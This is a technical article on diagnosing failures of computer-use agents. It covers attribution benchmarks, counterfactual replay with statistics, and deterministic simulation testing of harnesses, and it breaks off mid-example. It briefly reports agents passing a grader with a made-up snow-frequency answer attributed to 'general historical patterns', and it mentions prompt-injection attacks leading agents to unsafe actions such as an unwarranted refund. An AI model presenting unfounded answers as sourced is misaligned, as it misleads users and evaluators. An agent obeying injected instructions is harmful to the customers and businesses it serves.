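In one real case, an agent had to make a line chart in LibreOffice. At step 21, it reasoned that the "Points and Lines" type was already selected, but the screenshot showed "Points Only" highlighted. It finished the chart wizard without another mistake, so every later step looks reasonable on its own.

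In another case, the agent had to turn faint slide numbers red. It meant to select the text, but its single click selected the frame around it. The agent then applied the formatting, and many steps later the numbers were still gray. Someone who started diagnosing the failure from the formatting steps would probably look for a fault in the color menu.

*TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) separates five points in a failure: its origin, its activation, the first visible deviation, the later symptoms and the final outcome. For example, an agent might copy the wrong account number at step 6 and paste it into a form at step 20. The form shows another customer's name at step 21, an error message appears at step 24, and the grader rejects the result. Correcting the name at step 21, the first visible deviation, would leave the wrong account number in the agent's notes, and the agent could use it again in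 the next form.

Researchers often call the origin the decisive error. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) defines it as the earliest step that introduces the error responsible for the failure. This assumes that one error was responsible, which is often too simple. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues restarted failed Claude runs with a human diagnosis in the prompt, the agent avoided the original error in 75 of 144 runs but made a new critical error in 46 of those. A model judged which errors were critical, and its judgments were rough. It found only 29 runs free of critical errors, but 46 runs succeeded. Still, a developer should expect some runs to make another critical error after the first is corrected.

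### Comparing a failed run with a successful one

When a failure is intermittent, a successful run of the same task is a useful reference. GUI-HARVEST examines a task if at least one of the task's three runs scores zero. Its analyst, Claude Sonnet 5, compares the application's final state with the instruction and finds where the runs diverge. It then checks whether the intended action, the executed action and the next screen are consistent, and identifies a decisive step in the failed run.

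An ordinary program then checks that the run and step cited in the diagnosis exist, that quoted text comes from that step, and that claims such as "the agent repeated this click" are true. These checks catch invented evidence, so they are worth running whenever a model writes the diagnosis. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show that the interpretation is right.

GUI-HARVEST uses these diagnoses to edit the harness. To see which evidence mattered, Yang and colleagues removed parts of it and measured how much the edited harness improved Qwen3-VL-32B's score:

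| Evidence used | Gain on 201 unseen tasks | Gain on all 361 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and three runs per task | 10.2 points | 12.3 points |
| One run per task | 4.4 points | 4.5 points |
| No visual evidence | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |

With five runs per task, the gain on all tasks was about 11 points, so the extra runs did not help. These results measure the repaired harness's performance, so they are only indirect evidence of how good the diagnosis was. The single-run version probably also judged each proposed edit from one run per task, which would make it worse at choosing edits even if its diagnoses were equally good. The loss from removing screenshots is large enough that visual evidence almost certainly matters.

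### Why the first difference may not be the cause

The first step at which the two runs differ may not be the one that caused the failure. Runs tend to diverge within the first few steps, and many of these early differences must be harmless. For example, one run may open a menu while the other uses a keyboard shortcut, and both reach the same dialog.

The cause can also come before the first difference. If both runs select the wrong folder at step 3 and only one corrects it at step 9, the runs first differ at step 9. Comparing them reveals the missing correction but not the original mistake, which is in both recordings.

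Comparing runs works better when it covers only the states that matter to the task, such as the open document, the selected item and the saved values, and ignores the steps between them. If the runs diverge and then return to the same state, the divergence probably didn't cause the failure, though one run may still have lost time or context. The most useful difference is usually the first lasting one in a value that matters to the task.

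More runs help separate real causes from coincidences. With one failure and two successes, an unrelated oddity that appears in only one run has a one-in-three chance of being in the failed one. With four failures and six successes, an unrelated feature that appears in four runs has only a 1 in 210 chance of matching the failures exactly. But a long recording has many features, and if the developer checks 50 such unrelated ones, the chance that at least one matches by accident is about 21%.

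If the agent fails the task every time, there is no successful run to compare with the failed one. A run by a person or a stronger model can serve instead, but it will differ from the failed run in many more ways.

### Successful runs contain mistakes too

A successful run can include wrong steps, so it is not a clean reference. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) introduced GraceBench, a benchmark of 169 tasks in ten Android apps, in *How GUI Agents Fail*. They mapped each app as a graph of screens and the actions that connect them, then used a video recording of each run to place every step on that graph. A step could stay on a valid path, change nothing, leave the path or return to it.

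The study tested 11 models with short and detailed instructions, for a total of 3,718 runs. Of the 1,294 successful runs, 51.24% contained at least one deviation or loop, including 126 that had loops but no deviations. A deviation in a failed run is therefore weak evidence about the cause. A loop is somewhat stronger evidence, since with detailed instructions, 65% of failed runs contained one, compared with 21% of successful runs. But an agent often repeats an action because something earlier has already gone wrong, so a loop is a useful place to start tracing back to the cause.

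Success rates also don't show how agents handle their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, 64%, but returned to a valid path after only 56% to 58% of its deviations. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B returned after more than 80% of its deviations, yet solved only 17% to 24% of tasks. A strong model may deviate mainly where the task is hard, so these figures don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is worse at recovering from the same mistake. Even among the 1,301 runs that recovered from every deviation, only 31% succeeded.

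AI agents produced the step labels, and human experts checked a 10% sample. The apps ran on phones, so the percentages may not apply to desktops.

### How accurately people and models name the step

The two annotators in *CUADebug* chose the same step in 85.8% of runs before discussing them. This may overstate how well people agree, because the annotators were checking diagnoses that a model had already proposed.

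Annotators appear to agree less as runs get longer. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three annotators label each of 486 failed runs and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.91 on tool-using tasks that averaged 29 steps and 0.67 on coding tasks that averaged 120. Code may be harder to judge for reasons other than length, but people would probably agree even less about the 300-step runs in *OSWorld 2.0*.

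Models do much worse than people on computer-use runs:

| Method | Failed runs | Named the step exactly |
|---|---|---|
| CUADebug's debugger, with three different models | 144 Claude runs on OSWorld | 25% to 29% |
| The same models given the run in one prompt | The same 144 runs | 21% to 24% |
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 | 311 text-game runs with an inserted error | 56% to 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55 natural failures, mostly in agentic tasks | 55% |

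CUADebug's debugger is a model that chooses which steps to inspect and sees the screenshots before and after each one. In 45% to 48% of the Claude runs, it picked a step within two steps of the human answer. It chose the right category in 54% to 61%, but always answering "task reasoning and control" would have scored 53%. It named both the exact step and the right subtype in at most 19%.

These diagnoses were still useful as hints. When the agent restarted near the error with only its history, it completed 14% of the failed tasks. With a machine diagnosis it completed 28%, and with a human one 32%. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues point out that the conditions differed in more than the diagnosis. The result suggests that a hint can help without naming the exact cause, so a successful rerun does not confirm the diagnosis.

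The other two rows come from *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026), which studied whether benchmarks in this area measure what they seem to. One such benchmark, *Who&When Pro* (2026), has 12,326 failed runs with known errors. It replays the first part of a successful run exactly, inserts an error at one step and lets the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps the run only if the outcome changes from success to failure. This avoids relying on human opinion, but an agent that fails some of the time might have failed from that point even without the inserted error.

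Inserted errors can be too easy to recognize. On the 311 text-game runs, Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that scores each step by its own words alone, and it found the error every time. The inserted text may include a plain statement of the mistake or traces of how the text was made. In all but one run, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped at the faulty step, so choosing the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Two small models trained on these labels scored nearly 100%, then lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. A debugger that scores very well on such a benchmark may therefore be of little use on a real failure.

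On the 55 natural failures, a similar classifier was right only 20% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4.1, so GPT-4.1 was evidently using more than the wording of single steps.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that models score poorly largely because many failures have several reasonable explanations and the benchmarks accept only one. This is a fair criticism and would explain some of the near misses. It is less convincing for the OSWorld runs, where two people usually chose the same step and the debugger's choice was more than two steps from theirs over half the time. None of these studies tested the strongest models now available, which may do considerably better.

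Incomplete recordings also make it harder for models to find where a run went wrong. *TelemetrySuffBench* cites an earlier benchmark in which full traces, including the inputs each agent received, improved attribution by up to 76.5% over traces with outputs alone.

For now, a model is best used to suggest steps where the run may have gone wrong. The developer should ask it for several candidates, check that the quoted evidence exists, and read a few steps before and after each one. An entry on the final list might read, "Step 21: the model believed 'Points and Lines' was selected, but the screenshot shows 'Points Only'. Choosing the right type here should produce a chart with lines." The second sentence is a prediction, which the developer can test by restoring the state before step 21 and changing only that choice.

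## Testing a suspected cause by changing it and running on

A developer who suspects that a step caused a failure can restore the state just before that step, change one thing, and let the agent finish the task. If the agent succeeds more often from that state with the change than without it, what the developer changed probably contributed to the failure.

### Why reading the log is not enough

An agent that misreads a date at step 8 and fails at step 40 might have failed even if it had read the date correctly, and its log can't show whether it would have. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in the agent's history should test the claim by removing the suspected cause and rerunning the agent from that point.

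Counting failed runs can mislead about their cause. In one safety benchmark, 84.9% of the runs in which an attack led to an unsafe action had received the attack through an online service's reply rather than a local file. That figure mostly reflects how the developers built the benchmark, since 84.6% of the tasks delivered the attack that way. It is little evidence that agents trust services too much.

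The experiment supports a causal claim only if four things are true:

1. The restored state matches the original closely enough. The replay agreement rate is the evidence for this.
2. The changed and unchanged continuations differ in one respect only, with the same model, settings, harness and step limit.
3. The change actually took effect. If a new instruction told the agent to scroll down and it didn't, the run says little about scrolling.
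4. There are enough continuations to rule out chance, unless the replay is exact.

### What to change

| What changes | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Give the model a screenshot taken after the dialog has finished loading | Whether an incomplete screen misled it |
| Action | Select cost center 4710 instead of 4170 | Whether that choice led to the failure |
| History | Correct a wrong account number in the agent's notes | Whether the agent was relying on it |
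| Delay | Wait two seconds before typing | Whether the action came too early |
| Model sample | Let the model choose again from the same input | How much depends on chance |

*Causal Agent Replay* implements all of these except the delay, and can also switch to another model partway through a run.

History is the hardest of these to change cleanly. Deleting a wrong note also shortens the prompt, which may help the model by itself. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four kinds of edit that help separate such effects:

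- repairing earlier errors in place
- keeping the words the same but attributing them to a different source
- substituting harmless text of the same length
- inserting an error, an outdated value or a summary that was not there before.

In one cited experiment, the same wrong claim appeared either as the model's own thought or as a message from a user, a tool or a memory. When the source changed, the rate at which models openly corrected the claim changed by 23 to 93 percentage points.

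Editing the history may also create a situation that could never have occurred. Suppose an agent saves a file under the wrong name at step 12, and the developer corrects the name in the history but not on the disk. At step 13 the agent looks for a file that doesn't exist. This experiment measures the effect of changing what the agent was told while the file is still misnamed. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the developer has to restart before step 12 or change the history and the disk together.

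Replacing a screenshot is risky because the model may click on a button that the real screen doesn't have. Forcing a different action is safer, since the application responds to it normally. But the model's recorded explanation may still be for the original action, so the developer should remove or rewrite that explanation.

Other people in the task also have to respond to the new run, because a recorded reply might answer a question the agent no longer asks. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, uses a simulated user that gives new replies in each continuation.

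### When a repair is only a lucky sample

The model samples new outputs in every continuation, so a run can succeed by chance even if the change had no effect. Repeated attempts make such a success more likely.

*Repair or Resample?* (August 2026) compared ways to fix 536 failed runs on web tasks from three systems in which several AI agents work together. Rerunning a failed task up to three times without feedback fixed 6.9% of the failures. Showing the system its failed answer and asking it to reflect fixed 4.3%, and adding advice from a critic fixed 3.7%.

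Successes were also unstable. The researchers reran each of 54 successful runs three times, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. All the runs used a hosted model at temperature 0.

A rerun can pass the grader even if the original problem remains. One task asked how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years, and the agents could not get the weather records from the web pages. In a rerun, they still had no records but gave the accepted answer, 30%, and said it was based on general historical patterns.

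To avoid redrawing the whole run, the researchers built a recorder called SymTrace. It restarts the system, returns the saved model and tool responses up to a chosen step, and then lets the rest run live. They list four conditions for this to reproduce the earlier steps:

1. The task, starting state, code and settings are the same.
2. Given the same inputs and responses, the system's own code always does the same thing.
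3. The recorder captured every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the state.
4. The replay returns a saved response only after checking the position and content of the request, and it checks each rebuilt step against a hash.

The model and outside services don't have to be deterministic. The third condition is the hardest to meet for a computer-use agent because the desktop has so many inputs. The live part of the run also needs a restored desktop because saved responses don't recreate files.

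Holding the earlier steps fixed made failures easier to reproduce, but they still didn't recur every time. The same failure occurred in 68.0% of full reruns and 80.8% of replays that went live at the failed step. It occurred in all three attempts for 41.4% of cases with full reruns and 52.4% with replays. Every reused step matched the recording, so the remaining variation came from the live part or from errors by the model that judged whether two failures were the same. In one case, Wikipedia's server had answered the original request but rejected the one in the replay for exceeding its rate limit.

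In 71% of cases, the replay reused only two or three steps. Its advantage over a full rerun was about 10 percentage points in those cases and 26 points in cases with at least nine reused steps. This is encouraging for computer-use agents, whose runs are usually longer.

The researchers then tried a targeted repair. A monitor flagged a suspicious step, SymTrace replayed the run up to it, and the system added a message describing the evidence of a problem. With one attempt, this fixed 20.1% of the failures. A general request to check the work fixed 3.7% when inserted at a random step and 1.3% when inserted at the last step.

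Luck can't explain a gap that large. But the targeted repair differed from these controls in both the step and the message, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered. Continuing from the flagged step without changes would have been a better control.

*ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing agent failures, has such a control. It replaces one action and runs five continuations, then puts the original action back and runs five more. The measured effect is

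success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

Both sets go through the same restore procedure, so a fault in that procedure is unlikely to be mistaken for an effect of the new action. However, five runs per set are too few to judge a single failure, since three successes against one would give p = 0.52.

The right comparison depends on what was changed. If the change is a different action, the unchanged continuations should repeat the original action, because a model that chooses again may correct itself. A change to the prompt comes before the model chooses, so the model should choose again in both the changed and unchanged continuations.

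### A worked diagnosis

In this invented example, an agent often fails to export a spreadsheet as a CSV file. The recording of a failed run shows the agent opening the save dialog and typing a file name, but the first few letters of the name are missing from the next screenshot. The model had requested both actions in one reply, and the harness started typing 0.3 seconds after opening the dialog. The developer suspects the dialog was not ready.

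The harness has a snapshot from just before the dialog opened. The developer chooses three conditions, with 20 continuations each, and runs all 60 in random order so that a slow period on the server doesn't affect only one condition. A continuation succeeds if the right file, with the right contents, is in the right folder at the end.

| Condition | Successes | Fisher's exact test against unchanged |
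|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8 of 20 | |
| Reworded prompt with the same meaning | 9 of 20 | p = 1.0 |
| Two-second wait after opening the dialog | 18 of 20 | p = 0.002 |

Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would produce such an uneven split. The unchanged and waiting continuations had 26 successes and 14 failures between them. If the wait made no difference, every way of dividing those 40 results into two groups of 20 would be equally likely. The probability that the waiting group would get 18 or more of the successes is

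[C(26,18) × C(14,2) + C(26,19) × C(14,1) + C(26,20)] / C(40,20) = 0.0011.

Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives 0.0022.

The wait raised the success rate by 50 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 to 70. It almost certainly helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The reworded prompt is a placebo because it gives the model a new input without addressing the suspected cause. If it had also succeeded 18 times, almost any change might fix this task, and the dialog might have nothing to do with the failure.

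Testing many suspected causes makes false alarms more likely. With ten irrelevant changes and a 5% threshold, the chance that at least one appears to work is about 40%. A simple correction is to multiply each p-value by the number of changes tested. In this example, that gives about 0.004 for the wait, which is still convincing.

The developer still doesn't know how the wait helps. It gives the dialog time to accept typing, but it also delays the next screenshot, which may then show a more complete screen. To test the first explanation separately, the harness can deliver the recorded typing action at different times without calling the model. If the file name is cut off at 0.3 seconds and complete at 2.3 seconds, the timing of the typing is enough to explain the missing letters, without the model's later decisions.

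The two failures with the wait are also worth examining, because the dialog may sometimes take longer than two seconds or there may be a second fault. A sensible repair would have the harness wait until the dialog can accept text. Because all 60 continuations began from one snapshot, the developer should then test the repair on full runs.

### Testing corrected plans automatically

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, automated this kind of experiment for systems where one agent, the orchestrator, plans the work and instructs the others. DoVer works as follows:

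1. A model splits the log of a failed run wherever the orchestrator made a new plan.
2. For each part, the model names a suspicious step and writes a corrected plan or instruction.
3. The system restores the state before that step, inserts the correction and continues. It does this three times.
4. If at least two of the three continuations succeed, DoVer counts the suspicion as validated.

Splitting the log makes sense because one run may contain several attempts, each with its own mistake. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 failures that other researchers had labeled with a single decisive step. They found 14 of the labels uncertain, nine of them because the agent had tried several strategies in one run.

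On web research tasks, 18% of the edited continuations succeeded in two harder sets and 28% in an easier one. On math problems, 49% succeeded. The agents used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so these figures are weak evidence of how current agents would perform.

The most useful idea in DoVer is probably its "inconclusive" category, which covered between 29% and 67% of the suspicions on the web tasks. It mostly contains cases where the agents didn't carry out the correction. In one case, the correction was for a web-browsing agent to go straight to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no command for that and scrolled down one screen, so the run's failure was not evidence against the suspicion. After Ma and colleagues added the missing command and improved how the agent handled PDFs, three of the inconclusive cases became solvable.

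In another case, DoVer's hypothesis was that the agent had not managed to open a data file. The agent had already opened the file in the original run. When instructed to open it, the agent did so again and still failed, which was a fair reason to reject the hypothesis.

Ma and colleagues' validation rule is weak because it compares the edited continuations with the original failure, not with unchanged continuations. If an unchanged agent would succeed 40% of the time from the same step, a useless correction would still pass the two-out-of-three rule 35% of the time. They also tried two methods of prompting the system to revise its final answer, and neither fixed any of 26 failures. But those methods act at the end of the run, so they don't show how often an unchanged agent would succeed if it continued from the middle.

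A correction can also work without identifying the original mistake. Telling the agent the right answer would fix almost any run, from almost any step. Ma and colleagues found that several different corrections could each repair the same failure. A good test therefore changes as little as possible.

### Measuring the chance of success at each step

When no single cause stands out, a developer can measure how the agent's chance of success changes during the run. *Causal Agent Replay* keeps every step before step k as recorded, lets the model choose again at step k, and continues the run from there. It repeats this many times, then does the same for the other steps.

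Choosing again at one step also means choosing again at every later one, so a change in the outcome may come from a later step. Suppose a support agent looks up an order, decides to issue a refund because of a malicious instruction in the customer's message, and then issues it. Starting again from the lookup prevents some refunds, but only because the agent makes the decision again. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference, which in this example is the decision to issue the refund.

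Some runs fail only if two steps both go wrong. Suppose each step independently goes wrong 30% of the time when the model chooses again. Redrawing only the second step lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, a reduction of 70 points. Starting from the first step redraws both and lowers the rate to 9%, a reduction of 91 points. Testing the steps one at a time therefore means attributing 91 points to the first and 70 to the second, which adds up to 161 points, although redrawing both lowers the rate by only 91.

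The method can divide the credit between steps using Shapley values, a formula from game theory. Each step's share is the average effect of keeping its recorded action, taken over every possible order of adding the steps. In this example, keeping one mistake raises the failure rate by 21 points if the other step is still free to vary, and by 70 points if the other mistake is already kept. Each step's share is the average, 45.5 points, for a total of 91. In a simulated test with the same total, the method estimated shares of 44 and 45 points.

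*Causal Agent Replay* has been tested only on simulated runs with known causes, and its demonstrations use mock tools that always return the same responses. The design is sound but still needs testing on a desktop.

There is much more evidence for a related method. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define the value of the first t steps of a run as

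V(hₜ) = the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues after step t with its remaining steps.

Here hₜ is the history up to step t. V starts at the agent's ordinary success rate on the task and ends at 0 in a failed run. The drop at each step, V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ), measures how much that step lowered the chance of success, and the drops add up to the starting value. Redrawing the action at step k in *Causal Agent Replay* measures V(hₖ₋₁).

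In this October 2026 study, a coding agent attempted 150 software-repair tasks eight times each. Only 21 tasks had between two and six successes, and the researchers used failed runs from these, since a task that the agent nearly always fails has no value to lose. They then estimated V as follows:

1. Re-execute the recorded commands in a fresh container, comparing the output and changed files with the recording after every step. Discard the run at the first mismatch.
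2. Run eight continuations from the start, from every fifth step up to step 50, from every tenth step after that, and from the step before the end.
3. Where neighboring estimates differ by at least 25 percentage points, test the steps between them to narrow down the drop.
4. Raise the number of continuations on both sides of the largest such drop to 32.
5. Look for a point of no return, after which the chance of success is below 15% with 95% confidence. No successes in 24 continuations is enough to establish this for one step.

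Re-execution exactly reproduced 70 of 94 runs by the main agent and 80 of 111 by a second, weaker one. Most of the remaining runs printed values that changed each time, such as random tokens. Both agents used only a command line and had no network access, so a desktop agent's runs would probably match less often.

In one failed run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations started after step 5, but in none of the 32 started after step 6. Step 6 was a harmless file search, but the agent had just decided to look for the bug in the wrong part of the program. Three of the four AI models given the log picked step 17 as the cause, where the agent first stated the wrong diagnosis in full. The fourth picked step 49, a test that passed.

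Across 47 failed runs, those four models named 162 steps as the first mistake. Only seven of these steps coincided with the largest drop in the chance of success, and for 66% of the 162, the chance did not drop at all. The steps a human annotator chose showed no drop in five of the ten cases tested. Many steps that look like mistakes therefore do no harm, or happen when the agent is already bound to fail.

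The method also doesn't always identify a single step as the main cause. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the measured curves, it found the exact step with the largest drop in only 28% of attempts and came within three steps of it in 47%.

The step limit also affects the results, because continuations that start later have fewer steps left. About 31% of continuations ran out of steps. When the researchers gave ten runs the full number of steps again, the largest drop moved later in four of them.

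The point of no return came a median of six steps after the largest drop. *Causal Agent Replay*'s rule selects the last chance to save the run, so that step may also come well after most of the damage. A developer looking for the cause should usually start with the largest drop and read the few steps before it.

### Using the same random seeds in both arms

Some of the difference between changed and unchanged continuations comes from chance, such as a slow page load in one of them. Using the same random numbers in both can remove part of this chance variation. The developer picks 20 seeds, runs both continuations once with each seed, and compares the two results for each seed.

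If X and Y are the outcomes of the two conditions, then

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

Sharma (2025) explains in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* that sharing seeds between two conditions helps when their outcomes tend to rise and fall together. If a seed that makes one condition succeed tends to make the other fail, pairing makes the comparison noisier. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), which studies shared randomness in agent training, gives a counterexample to the general claim that sharing randomness reduces variance.

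Pairing is most useful when the difference in success rates is small. For rates of 40% and 90%, as in the spreadsheet example, perfect pairing would reduce the number of runs needed by only about a quarter. For rates of 40% and 45%, the reduction could be about 90%. McNemar's test is the right one for paired results, because Fisher's test assumes that the two groups are independent.

The continuations can easily share a random seed in the environment, where it can control page delays or simulated network faults. But they soon stop using the same random numbers for the same events. If the changed agent makes one extra request, every later request gets the number meant for the one after it. A better design ties each number to an event, such as the third time the orders page loads, so an extra request elsewhere doesn't change the number that event gets.

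Sharing seeds in the model is less reliable. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) shares them to compare models on single prompts. In long agent runs, however, the contexts soon differ, and the same random number then selects a token from a different probability distribution. *Causal Agent Replay* leaves this problem for future work.

### Cost and hosted models

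The 60 continuations in the spreadsheet example take a little over two hours if each has 20 steps and the model takes 6.5 seconds per step, or less if several copies of the desktop run at once. Shen and colleagues used an average of 331 continuations to analyze one failed run, which would take about 12 hours at the same rate. It therefore makes sense to read the log first and save the full curve for important failures with no obvious candidate cause.

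A quicker test compares only the next action. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), a paper on improving what agents keep in their context, holds the earlier steps fixed, edits the model's input at one decision, and compares samples of the next action from the original and edited versions. Drawing 100 replies one after another takes about 11 minutes and doesn't require a desktop. If the edit doesn't change the action, it is unlikely to change the outcome through that decision. If the action does change, the developer still has to continue the run to find out whether the new action helps. The test doesn't help with timing faults, where the model chose the right action but the click came at the wrong moment.

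Hosted models can't give exact replays, but the spreadsheet experiment required only that the unchanged continuations behave, on average, as the original agent would have from that state.

The objection is stronger for claims about one particular run. With a hosted model, a developer can find out that adding a wait raises the success rate from 40% to 90%, but can't show that it would have made the run that a user complained about succeed. The provider may also change the model partway through the experiment, so all the conditions, including the unchanged continuations, should run on the same day and in mixed order.

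## Testing the evaluation harness by deterministic simulation

The fault in the spreadsheet example was in the harness, which started typing before a dialog was ready. Faults like this are hard to test for because they appear only when a page is slow, a reply gets lost or a program crashes at a particular moment. A test suite that runs against a fast local website may never trigger these faults, and a developer who sees one in a real evaluation may not see it again.

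Deterministic simulation testing helps with both problems. The developer runs the real harness code against a simulated desktop, model and grader, and one seed determines when each of them is slow or fails. Running thousands of seeds tests many combinations of delays and failures, and a seed that exposes a fault will expose it again on every run of the same code. The results show whether the harness works but don't measure how good the agent is.

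### How FoundationDB and TigerBeetle test a database

The method became known through distributed databases, which keep copies of data on several machines and have to survive crashes and lost messages. FoundationDB's developers wrote their simulator before the database. According to engineers quoted by pierrez in *Correct and robust, choose both*, the developers worked only in simulation for the first 18 months.

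The simulator runs the real database code and replaces the parts that touch the outside world:

- Network: sending a packet puts it in a queue, and the simulator chooses when to deliver it, or drops it.
- Disk: the simulator models each drive's speed and free space, so a drive can fill up.
- Clock: the time is just a number. When every simulated machine is waiting, the simulator can jump to the next event, so a 30-second timeout takes almost no real time.
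- Scheduling: all the machines share one thread, so their steps always happen in the same order.
- Randomness: every random choice comes from one seeded generator.

Will Wilson, who worked on FoundationDB, recalls in a passage quoted by Willison (2024) that the developers could add more logging each time they repeated a failing run.

FoundationDB runs tens of thousands of simulations every night, with far more failures than a real data center would have. One of the most effective faults for finding bugs is "swizzle-clogging", in which the simulator picks some machines at random, blocks their network connections one by one over a few seconds, and unblocks them in a random order. The database must stay correct throughout. In one test, transactions keep rearranging records that form a ring, and the records must still form a ring afterwards.

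Former members of the FoundationDB team started Antithesis, a company that sells this kind of testing. Its *We've built bug-free software. So can you* reports that users found only one bug in FoundationDB before Apple bought it in 2015. Antithesis benefits from this claim, and the number of reported bugs depends on how many people use a product, but one is still very few for a distributed database.

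TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, has a simulator with the same basic design. TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* explains that the simulator checks for safety, meaning that something bad never happens, and liveness, meaning that something good eventually does. The simulator also checks these properties inside the database. Whenever one copy of the database commits a request, the simulator compares its checksum with those of the other copies that have committed it. A test that used only the public interface would miss a disagreement between copies until it caused a wrong answer.

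Internal checks are useful for a harness too. For example, if the harness sends a click twice but logs it once, only the desktop's own record shows the second click.

### Testing a program without rewriting it

Replacing every source of nondeterminism is difficult. S2's *Deterministic simulation testing for async Rust* describes a data system whose developers tested it on a single thread with seeded random numbers and a simulated network, but still could not reproduce some failures. The differences between runs included timestamps in web traffic and the behavior of Rust's hash tables. The developers fixed this by overriding the system functions that return the time and random numbers. They also added a test that runs the same seed twice and compares the detailed logs. Any simulator should have such a test. By the time the article was written, their simulations had helped find 17 notable bugs.

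Antithesis avoids the rewrite by running ordinary programs in a deterministic virtual machine. The hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, sits between the programs and the hardware. brink.dev (2026), which describes a similar hypervisor called Bedrock, argues that this is the right place to control nondeterminism because all of it ultimately comes from the hardware. For example, the hypervisor can set the time value that a program gets from the processor.

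The FreeBSD Foundation's *Antithesis Pioneering Deterministic Hypervisors with FreeBSD and Bhyve* explains that Antithesis heavily modified an existing hypervisor, bhyve, and runs containers inside one virtual machine. The whole system uses a single processor core, and Antithesis says it works with any x86 program. Unlike rr, Antithesis can repeat a run without recording it.

Anything outside the virtual machine still needs a stand-in, as Antithesis' *Deterministic simulation testing* acknowledges. For an agent harness, that includes a hosted model.

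### Building a simulated desktop

A harness is much smaller than a database, so rewriting it for simulation is realistic. The main change is to pass the harness its clock, random-number generator and connections from outside. Eaton (2024), in *What's the big deal about Deterministic Simulation Testing?*, shows how to do this in pseudocode. Instead of the computer's own sleep function, the harness calls `clock.sleep(2)`, which waits two real seconds in production but only advances the simulated time in a test.

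Polar Signals' *Deterministic Simulation Testing in Rust* (2025) describes a stricter design, in which components can interact only through messages. In production the messages travel over a network, and in tests a single thread delivers them. This design would suit a harness because its model, desktop and grader already communicate mostly through requests and replies.

A simulated desktop with a three-field form, a "Submit" button and a list of saved claims is enough to test most of the harness's timing. A "screenshot" can be a text description of the form, together with the time the harness took it.

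A recording or a script can stand in for the model. A recording is easier to make, but it stops being useful once a simulated fault changes the screen, because the next request no longer matches the saved one. A script is a short program that reads the simulated screen and chooses an action, so it can repeat a click that had no effect. Three scripts are useful: one that solves the task, one that does nothing, and one that sends random and badly formed actions.

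The simulator then adds faults:

| Fault | What the simulator does | Harness mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Slow page | Delays a change on the screen | Taking the next screenshot too early |
| Dropped action | Discards a click and sends no reply | Logging the click as done |
| Late reply | Performs a click but delays the confirmation | Sending the click again |
| Stale screenshot | Returns the previous image | Saving an old image under a new step |
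| Model API timeout | Delivers a reply after the harness has asked again | Carrying out both replies |
| Grader race | Starts grading while the application is still saving | Giving finished work a zero |
| Crash during reset | Restarts the desktop halfway through | Starting the next task with old files |

### Properties that should always hold

The simulator also needs to know what counts as a mistake. Five properties cover most of what a harness has to get right:

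1. No action executes twice. Each action the model requests gets its own number, and the simulated desktop counts how often it carried out each number. If the model deliberately asks for the same click again, the new request gets a new number.
2. No score exists without a completed grading. Every score must match a result that the grader returned for that run after the last action had finished. If the grader crashed, the result is "invalid".
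3. A reset leaves no trace of the previous task. After each reset, the simulator compares files, cookies, the clipboard and logins with those of a desktop that has never run a task. A delayed click that arrives during the next task also counts as a trace.
4. A known-good solution always passes. This must hold for every seed when there are no faults. When there are faults, the run may end as "invalid" but never as a failure.
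5. Every run ends. Once the faults stop, the harness must finish within a set amount of simulated time and record why the run ended.

A harness could satisfy the fourth property by marking every run that contains a fault as invalid, so the simulator should also count how often the good solution passes and report a sudden drop. If the do-nothing script ever passes a task that requires a change, the grader or the reset is broken.

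A test with one task might look like this:

```python
def simulate(seed):
    rng     = Random(seed)
    queue   = EventQueue()      # earliest first, ties in order added
    clock   = SimClock(queue)
    faults  = Faults(rng, limit=20)
    desktop = SimDesktop(clock, queue, faults)
    model   = ScriptedModel("good solution", queue, faults)
    grader  = SimGrader(desktop, queue, faults)
    harness = Harness(clock, rng, desktop, model, grader)  # real code

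    harness.start("expense claim")        # run, grade, then reset
    while not harness.finished:
        check(not queue.empty() and clock.now < ONE_HOUR)
        event = queue.pop()
        clock.now = event.time
        event.run()                       # may add more events
        check(desktop.most_runs_of_one_action() <= 1)
        check(harness.score is None or grader.completed)

    check(harness.result in ["pass", "invalid"])
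    check(desktop.state() == clean_desktop_state())

for seed in range(10_000):
    try:
        simulate(seed)
    except Exception as error:
        print(CODE_VERSION, seed, error)
```

If a simulated run takes 20 milliseconds, 10,000 runs take a little over three minutes. The same number of live runs, with 30 steps each and 6.5 seconds per model reply, would take about 23 days on one machine.

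### Finding, replaying and shrinking a bug

Suppose 23 of the 10,000 seeds break the first property, and the first of these is seed 4127. The developer turns on detailed logging and runs that seed again. The logging code must not draw random numbers or add events, or it will change the run. The log shows:

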